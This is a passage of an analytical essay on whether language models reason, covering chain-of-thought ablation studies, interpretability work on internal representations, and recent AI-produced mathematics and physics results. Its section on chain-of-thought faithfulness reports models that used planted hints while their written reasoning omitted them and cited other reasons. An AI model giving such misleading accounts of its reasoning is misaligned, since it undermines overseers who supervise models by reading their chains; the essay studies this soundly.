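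This is strong evidence against judging a model's answer by how sensible its chain looks. Kambhampati thinks it supports his hypothesis of approximate retrieval. The models may instead have learned to use the tokens as a private code, in which a step that is wrong in English still represents a useful intermediate state. Or they may have learned to do most of the task without the chain.

The results don't generalise to every model that writes steps. In the experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, steps helped a small model a great deal when they included each new equation and hardly at all when they didn't. Whether a model uses its written steps seems to depend on what it learned to do with them, which we can find out only by testing that model.

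### Changing one step at a time

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on eleven open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They took a chain of thought that a model had written for a mathematics problem, slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the chain off after that step and added the words "The final result is". They then measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer.

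They did this twice for every step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those changed too. If N is the difference that the step made to the probability with the earlier steps intact, and S is the difference it made with them altered, then the step's score is

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|).

TTS stands for "True-Thinking Score". In the conference hall example, suppose a model writes that 36 × 40 = 1,440 and then that 36 × 7 = 252. Changing 252 to 255 might lower the probability of 1,692 from 0.90 to 0.50 when the first step is intact, and from 0.12 to 0.08 when it isn't. The score would be the average of the two drops, ½ (0.40 + 0.04) = 0.22. It includes the second measurement because a step can look unnecessary only because the other steps already supply the same information.

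Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or lower, meaning that changing the step moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones throughout the chains. When a smaller model attempted AIME problems, only 6.4 per cent of its steps scored above 0.3.

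Removing steps had the effect that these scores would suggest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps, and lost accuracy quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains shortened in this way. Its chains on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and it still solved 88 per cent of the problems. (The paper describes this as a reduction of 66 per cent, but 66 per cent is roughly what remained.)

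In some of the decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. Kempt and Lavie count a model as reasoning if it tests what it has produced and revises it. But a sentence beginning "Wait, let me verify" is poor evidence that a model does this if the answer would have been the same without it.

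The score probably exaggerates how much of a chain is idle, though. A model given "36 × 7 = 255" may correct the error and use 252, as a careful person would, and the step will then seem to have had no influence. Stopping the chain immediately after a step can also lower the scores of early steps. If a problem needs twenty steps, the model may be unable to give the answer after the second, whether or not the numbers in that step are right, so the step scores close to zero even if everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tended to score higher. People also write down dead ends and repeat themselves, even when their working helps them reach the answer.

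Even on a generous reading of the scores, much of what these models write can be removed with little loss. But the same experiment shows that a minority of steps strongly affect the answer through the numbers they contain. This is evidence against the idea that chains of thought are only a warm-up.

### Does the chain tell the truth?

A step can influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the question. Models relied on the hint, but their chains of thought left it out and gave other reasons. Other studies found that models had settled on an answer before they finished writing the steps that supposedly led to it. If the user mentioned that a colleague once liked a certain hotel, the trip planner might choose that hotel because of the remark but write a paragraph about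 its distance from the venue.

Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the chain is faithful.

Unfaithfulness is a serious fault for people who want to supervise a model by reading its chain of thought. It matters less for deciding whether the model reasons, because none of the philosophical accounts described earlier requires a reasoner to report its own reasoning accurately. Grice thought that Jill had reasoned even if she supplied her premise only afterwards. But an unfaithful chain does remove a piece of evidence. If the planner's "so" doesn't reflect how it chose Sunday, we can't cite the word to show that it took the opening day as a reason.

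### When the chain does the work

Bubeck regards the chain of thought as the reasoning itself. Quanta Magazine asked him whether OpenAI had used anything beyond the model's own chain, such as the proof checker Lean, to solve the unit distance problem. He found the question odd. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said, and people don't use Lean when they reason. He also said that OpenAI had released the chain publicly, but according to the magazine, it released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can check the mathematics in the summary but can't tell from it which of the original steps mattered.

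His view is nevertheless more plausible for a hard research problem than for the benchmark questions in most of these experiments. On an easy question, a model may be able to produce the answer in one pass, and then whatever it writes will seem to have no effect on the answer. One pass isn't enough for a problem with many steps that each depend on the last, so something in the chain has to hold the intermediate results. If a model needs thousands of tokens of algebra to reach a solution, it is unlikely to have had that solution before it started writing.

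This reconciles much of the evidence. Wrong or meaningless chains can be harmless when the model doesn't need the chain or needs only extra parallel computation, and a chain can be indispensable in other cases. But this doesn't fully vindicate Bubeck, because a chain that is necessary as a whole may still contain many steps that contribute nothing, and a chain written in a code nobody could read would satisfy Merrill and Sabharwal's result. "Reasoning like a human" would require the steps to play the role their English meaning suggests. Researchers could test this on the original chain by changing a lemma halfway through and checking whether the later argument changes as a mathematician would expect.

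### Reading and changing what is inside

Zhao and colleagues also studied what happens inside a model when it uses a step. They calculated the average difference between the network's internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding this difference to the activity for a step could make the model rely on a step it had been ignoring, and subtracting the difference could make the model disregard a step that had misled it. So whether a step counts also depends on the network's internal state, not just the text.

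Researchers study such states in two main ways. At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In probing, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to work out some fact from these vectors. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a probe may detect from the vectors that the subject is plural. That shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it.

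Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses the information in its vectors. They change the vectors and see whether the output changes accordingly. When they erased the information about singular and plural from a model, it became worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Millière and Buckner describe how to combine probes and interventions to explain an error. If a model writes "are" after a singular subject, researchers can use a probe to check whether its internal state wrongly represents the subject as plural. If correcting that state also corrects the verb, the misrepresentation probably caused the mistake.

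A researcher could apply the same procedure to the trip planner by finding the state that represents a Monday opening and changing it to Thursday, without changing the text. If the planner then booked Wednesday flights, its choice would depend on its representation of the conference's opening day. If it still booked Sunday flights, its choice would have to depend on something else, perhaps the word "conference".

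### The Othello board

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of internal representation was a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. A probe could read the position on the board from the network's activity. Interventions have since added evidence that the network uses this information. When researchers changed the internal state for one square to represent a disc of the other colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given hadn't changed.

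This result is difficult to explain if the network only remembers which moves tend to follow which. It supports a requirement that Shea, Buckner and the other accounts that don't mention persons share, which is that inference must operate on representations. It fits Buckner's lower bound especially well, because a board represented in a network's activity is closer to a mental map than to a set of sentences.

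According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that the network calculates the board with a "bag of heuristics", local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single, consistent method. Nikankin and colleagues also found a bag of heuristics in language models doing sums. So a network can represent its subject matter accurately and use that representation without having the content-general procedure that a programmer would write. It would probably make mistakes on positions where most of the local rules fail together, but those positions may be too rare to noticeably affect an accuracy score.

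### Following a chain of variables

Other networks do learn a general procedure. In an experiment from 2025 that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a transformer on short programs in which variables take their values from other variables. A simple program of this kind might be:

a = 7; b = 4; c = a; d = c; what is d?

The answer is 7, found by tracing d back to c, c to a, and a to the number. A network that always chose the first number, or the one nearest the end, would sometimes be right by luck. Early in training, the network relied on shallow rules tied to particular contents. Later it learned to use attention to pass information from one assignment to the next, and to use its vectors as a kind of addressable memory. Interventions showed that this mechanism followed the structure of the program regardless of the variables and values.

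This is the clearest example so far of a content-general transition in Shea's sense, and it developed only from training on examples. We don't yet know whether the network also makes bare inferential transitions.

The researchers trained this network on one artificial task, where a general procedure was the best way to succeed. A commercial language model learns from text on many subjects, and it can predict much of that text better by learning common patterns, such as that conferences tend to open on Mondays.

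### Logic against belief

Studies of larger models suggest that both kinds of process operate in the same network. Yang et al., in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified three stages in how language models continue an abstract pattern such as "wug fim wug, dax lom dax, zup blick", where the next word should be "zup". In the early layers, parts of the network turn the words into abstract variables based on how they relate to one another, so "wug" and "dax" both become something like "the first item". In the middle layers, other parts continue the pattern of variables. Later layers find the word that the predicted variable stands for in the current case. The middle stage would work equally well for words the model had never seen together, which distinguishes a content-general process from a memory of similar text.

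Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models can form a circuit, a part of the network responsible for a particular ability, that handles syllogisms regardless of their subject. But when the logic conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, knowledge in other parts of the network can override the circuit. For example, the argument "All fish can climb trees; salmon are fish; so salmon can climb trees" is valid but has an absurd conclusion, so a model might reject it despite having computed that it is valid.

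This finding changes how we should interpret the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues measured. Judging from behaviour alone, a model that does better on believable arguments might have no logical procedure, only a tendency to favour conclusions that sound right. The circuit suggests that the model has a logical procedure but that interference sometimes hides it, which is similar to how psychologists often explain the same errors in people. It also supports Shea's suggestion that a single system can use content-specific and content-general processes together. This doesn't help someone who needs a model to reason correctly from surprising premises, since interference is most likely to override the circuit in those cases.

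### Symbols made of vectors

The most extensive recent study of this kind is *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale. It starts from an old puzzle about how a list of numbers can represent structure. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total.

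A solution that Paul Smolensky, one of the group, proposed in 1990 is to give each position in a structure, called a role, a vector of its own. The network then multiplies the vector for each word by the vector for its role before adding everything up. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), and that the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a small grid for each pair. Ignoring the verb, the grids add up as follows:

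- cats as subject and dogs as object: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1);
- dogs as subject and cats as object: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The totals differ, and someone who knows the role vectors can recover which word fills which role. In general the representation is

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for an item, rᵢ is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network.

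Nobody built this formula into language models. To test whether they had learned to use something like it, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of grammatical transformation. They then replaced the model's vectors for the problem, at every layer, with those the formula gave, and let the model continue. Its accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Formulas that left out structure and treated the input as an unordered collection of words did worse.

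They also edited single parts of a representation. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. The researchers subtracted the vector for "3 in its position" and added the vector for "8 in that position", and the model answered −34, as if the problem had been −2 + 8 × −4. They could also leave an item as it was and move it to another role. These are some of the results:

| Edit to the internal vectors | Gave the expected answer |
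|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, the average was 90.3 per cent. The formula also predicted many combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it, such as a familiar word in a new position. That would hardly be possible if the model stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated items. Arithmetic was the exception, where the formula did not clearly beat chance on new combinations.

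Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports McCoy's comparison with a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots from close up and forms a picture from further away. McCoy and colleagues think that language models only approximate symbol systems. One reason is that the edits sometimes failed. Another comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for the full stop at the end. With complex sentences and vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder got 71 per cent exactly right. With the formula's tidier version of the vectors, it got 96 per cent right, although it had never seen those in training. The model's own vectors seem to contain the structure along with a good deal of noise, or something else that the formula doesn't capture.

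Of the findings about internal activity, this one bears most directly on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement that the inputs to a bare inferential transition have parts that can recur in other combinations. Critics have long doubted that vectors could meet this requirement. But the study concerns how the model represents its input, not how it gets from there to an answer. A model could represent the structure of both premises of a syllogism perfectly and then choose its conclusion by a crude rule. GPT-OSS did worst on syllogisms, getting 76 per cent correct.

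McCoy and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own account. Neural networks often do badly with new combinations, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when it appeared in training only as a subject. Fully systematic representations should make this easy. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training. The representations would then have the right form, but the network would lack the general ability that this form was supposed to explain. Many philosophers cared about the form only because of that ability.

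None of this would satisfy Boghossian's Taking Condition. A researcher can show that the state for the opening day causes the choice of arrival day, but one thought also causes the next in Boghossian's example of the depressive. The evidence for content-general circuits does make the model less like the depressive, because a variable-tracking circuit isn't limited to one subject, as the depressive's transition is. Interpretability researchers can't tell whether such a circuit could amount to a tacit taking until someone says what a tacit taking would look like in a network, or even in a brain.

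### From small networks to the largest ones

The variable-tracking network, a small transformer trained on a single task, learned a content-general procedure from examples. This one case is enough to refute the claim that the transformer design rules this out, but it doesn't show that a commercial model has learned such a procedure. Likewise, the bag of heuristics in the Othello network doesn't mean that a model with thousands of times as many parameters must work the same way.

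The work on language models trained on ordinary text only partly closes this gap. In their experiments with full stops, McCoy and colleagues examined seven language models, each the largest in its family that would run on a single graphics processor. The biggest had 27 billion parameters. They studied only GPT-OSS on the six tasks, because even one model took more than 3,000 hours of processor time. Their prompts were also short and regular, and the researchers had to guess the roles in advance. Nobody knows the roles in a plan for a trip to Lisbon, where a hotel may matter for its price, its distance from the venue and one traveller's taste.

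Some researchers are optimistic that larger models will be readable too. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one well-known image model, almost no neuron in the last layer had made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so that a second network has to untangle them before anyone can study the first.

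Knowing what most neurons respond to isn't enough to trace how thousands of them produce one inference. Independent researchers can attempt such tracing only on models whose parameters are public. The developers of the strongest models withhold both the parameters and the original chains of thought, so outsiders can't edit a step in the chain or change a vector in the computation that produces it.

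## Whether new mathematical and scientific results settle the matter

Outsiders can't inspect the strongest models, but they can read the proofs that these models write. Many people think those proofs have settled whether language models reason. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If nobody had found a proof before, a system that produces it can't have recalled it.
2. Finding the proof took many steps, most of which depended on earlier ones.
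3. A system that finds such a series of steps by itself is reasoning.
4. So the system that found the proof was reasoning.

The claim about recall holds for a complete proof but not for its parts, which may all have been published already. The claim about dependent steps is usually true of the finished proof but may be false of how the system found it. For example, the system may have tried a great many ideas, with a proof checker picking out the one that worked. Whether finding the steps amounts to reasoning depends on which account of reasoning one accepts and on how much of the work people or other software did.

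### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős saw that a grid gives more pairs if the unit is well chosen. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 makes all of these unit distances. At distance √1,105, there are 32. This method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. That grows only slightly faster than n, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

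In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved them wrong by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for a fixed δ greater than zero. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used number systems in which each number is specified by 2f whole numbers but still marks one point in the plane, and it let f grow. Roughly speaking, there are then n = cᶠ points, and each has uᶠ others at distance 1, where c and u are constants. Since uᶠ = n^δ when δ = log u / log c, the number of pairs is about n × n^δ, or n^(1+δ). The full proof also accounts for points near the edge, which have fewer partners.

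The model received the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. According to OpenAI (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model without special training in mathematics or added software for searching through proof strategies. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, say that the model generated the mathematics in one shot. People then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later version in Lean, which assumes two older theorems without proving them.

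Most of the ideas needed were already in the literature. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains why experts would still have missed the decisive step. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to choose one number system and take more and more points from it. Every system then gives about the same result as the ordinary grid, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size, without success.

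Tim Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, without deep insight, though he doesn't say that this happened. To make the idea more precise, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of finding a proof by

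2ᵏ + t,

where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would need. Someone without the hints could try every possible set, which means 1,024 sets if k = 10 but over a trillion if k = 40. Gowers guesses that k was fairly small here. The hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size.

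### Matrix multiplication

The matrix multiplication result is harder to attribute to a lucky example, because half of it is a statement about every possible algorithm. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply matrices split into four blocks using seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the method for each block multiplication lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. By 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2.

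In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the limit is 9/4, meaning that algorithms can get as close to 9/4 as anyone likes. According to Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, the proof started from identities for multiplying polynomials and used a framework that Strassen developed in the 1980s. The proof showed that such algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass then constructed one explicitly, but it is far too slow for any matrix that people use.

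On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no algorithm for matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. An algorithm with a lower exponent could be used to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But these networks have a minimum size, which OpenAI established with the help of companion papers, and enough rounds of compression would shrink them below it. So there can be no such algorithm. Lean has checked the result for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt the Lean proof and that two separate checking programs accepted it.

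We know less about how the model worked here than in the unit distance case. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the results in the October collection took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro each. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most of them came from one prompt to one agent. We can't tell from these figures how many attempts the November proof took, or whether a person suggested the detour through lists of words. The amount of search varies a great deal between projects. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI directed 10,000 agents for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

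The unit distance proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can find alone. The matrix proof is better evidence that a model's work can stay sound through a long argument, because a mistake in any of its main stages would have left the conclusion unproven.

### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to tell who did what. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, often by changing something in a calculation the contributor had recently published. Agents got no hints, but they could write and run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 without web search and 49 with it, the latter at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

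One problem concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. The closest published calculation is for five dimensions, so a solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. One of the physicists who published the five-dimensional calculation needed about a day to do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 found the published formulas and used them without adapting them, as we would expect from a system that matches templates. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer.

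Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the contributors rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers could have leaked into a model's training data. These cases are especially informative because a model that had memorised the wrong answers would have repeated them.

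The evidence also supports the sceptics in one respect. Most agents did about as well without web access as with it, even though some problems rely on formulas and notation from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They ran each test only once, so small differences between scores mean little. With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either.

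### The problems that models didn't solve

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

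For the October collection, OpenAI did report how many problems the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as special cases. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

A success rate of about one in eleven is far too high to be luck. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, 4,000 attempts would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of producing a success. The failures still matter for reliability, since someone with a single hard problem can't expect the model to solve it. The collection also weakens Gowers's reason for relief, because only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples. Even in May, he expected AI to solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they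 had looked.

### Recombining known techniques

After the unit distance result but before the autumn results, Kambhampati replied that the model is still doing approximate retrieval, "stitching together" familiar steps into a plausible result that someone then verifies. He accepts the achievement, and told Quanta Magazine that he only seems negative because other people are "way too positive", but the magazine reports that he is far from considering the question settled. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, also credits the results. In 2025 he and Ernest Davis wrote that even very successful scientists might list an Olympiad gold medal on their CVs for life.

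Some mathematicians describe the proofs in terms Kambhampati could use. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says that another of OpenAI's proofs starts where his paper left off and adds tricks that specialists in other areas probably knew. He also notes that OpenAI's account of the reasoning contains a leap of intuition at a crucial point, so readers can't see where the idea came from.

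The usual answer is that human mathematicians also recombine, search and check. Pass built on OpenAI's proof, which built on Strassen's work. A column published by the Mathematical Association of America acknowledges that the unit distance model was applying ideas mathematicians had already explored, but adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Wood thinks experts like the nine could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if they had had a reason to look for one.

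This answer shows that recombining known techniques is compatible with reasoning, but not that the model chose and fitted its pieces by reasoning. Kambhampati could say that people reason when they do this, while the model only retrieves pieces that usually go together. But the pieces of the unit distance proof did not usually go together. The number systems had to provide enough points at distance one to outweigh several other quantities that also grow with the size of the system. Alon and colleagues call the two lemmas that state these requirements "the key novelty". Retrieval can explain how a model came to consider such number systems, but it explains much less completely how the model found ones that met all the requirements at once.

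The experts' expectations are also evidence that the models weren't retrieving the most familiar answer. A model that followed the prevailing opinion in its training text would have tried to prove Erdős's conjecture and to lower the matrix exponent to 2. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, reports that most of the unit distance model's chain of thought was about finding a counterexample. A chain of thought isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the proof.

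### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell objects to inferring that a system reasons because it makes discoveries. Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has transformed computational biology. She told Quanta Magazine that it makes its predictions through "some kind of incredibly complex statistical associations" that nobody can spell out. So a system can produce important new scientific results without anyone needing to say that it reasons. Mitchell also recalls how hard it was in the 1990s to imagine that brute-force search could beat the world chess champion.

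The comparison with AlphaFold is a good objection to the claim that any great discovery requires reasoning. It is a weaker objection when the discovery is a proof, because AlphaFold outputs a structure, while a proof gives the reasons for its conclusion, and Lean or a mathematician can check that each step follows. A proof therefore can't be right for the wrong reasons, as a prediction can. But the reasons in a proof need not be what led the model to write it, as Boghossian's distinction between an argument and an inference implies.

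In Quanta Magazine's August 2026 podcast, Mitchell cites Clever Hans as a warning. This horse seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, but he was responding to small movements his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Nobody could have given the unit distance model such a cue, since nobody knew the answer. The same is true of the physics problems whose contributors had made mistakes.

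Mitchell's worry about trusting such systems when nobody can verify their output is harder to answer. A correct proof in number theory is weak evidence that the same model will give sound advice on a contract.

### Where answers can be checked

Critics also point out that these successes come from fields where people or programs can check the answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

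There is a similar gap within physics. Chandra and colleagues say that a physicist has to construct theories, ask the right questions of them, and turn those questions into calculations before there is a problem with a checkable answer. GPT-6 Astra did the calculations almost perfectly, but no agent had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own. In the physicists' experience, agents are also poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they propose focus on uninteresting details. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions.

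One possible explanation for the gap is that developers can check mathematical work automatically but have no equally good way to check whether a question is interesting. This would explain why models became good at mathematics first, but it doesn't show that they do mathematics without reasoning, since people also improve fastest where they get clear feedback. The gap matters more if reasoning must be general, as Mitchell thinks. A model with a general ability to reason should be able to use it in open-ended work too, unless something else holds it back, such as a lack of judgement about which questions matter.

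### Recall, interpolation and templates

These results rule out one kind of pattern completion described earlier, recall of a complete solution, because neither of the two proofs existed before and GPT-6 Astra correctly solved problems that the contributors themselves had gotten wrong. Interpolation between stored answers is also untenable as an explanation, because averaging two proofs doesn't produce a proof, and the contributors chose physics problems whose answers are hard to guess.

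The matrix proof is unlikely to have come from a single template for the whole solution. That explanation doesn't fit the unit distance proof well either, since following Erdős's construction in the obvious way leads back to his own result. Templates remain a serious possibility for many of the physics problems, which contributors made by altering published calculations. But GPT-6 Astra's templates would have to specify which parts of a calculation change with the problem, such as the number of dimensions, and how to rework them. Templates that flexible begin to resemble general procedures.

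The results could have come from a system that retrieves single steps and fits each one to what it has already established. Every line of the unit distance proof is compatible with both a sceptic's description of this process as approximate retrieval and a defender's description of it as reasoning.
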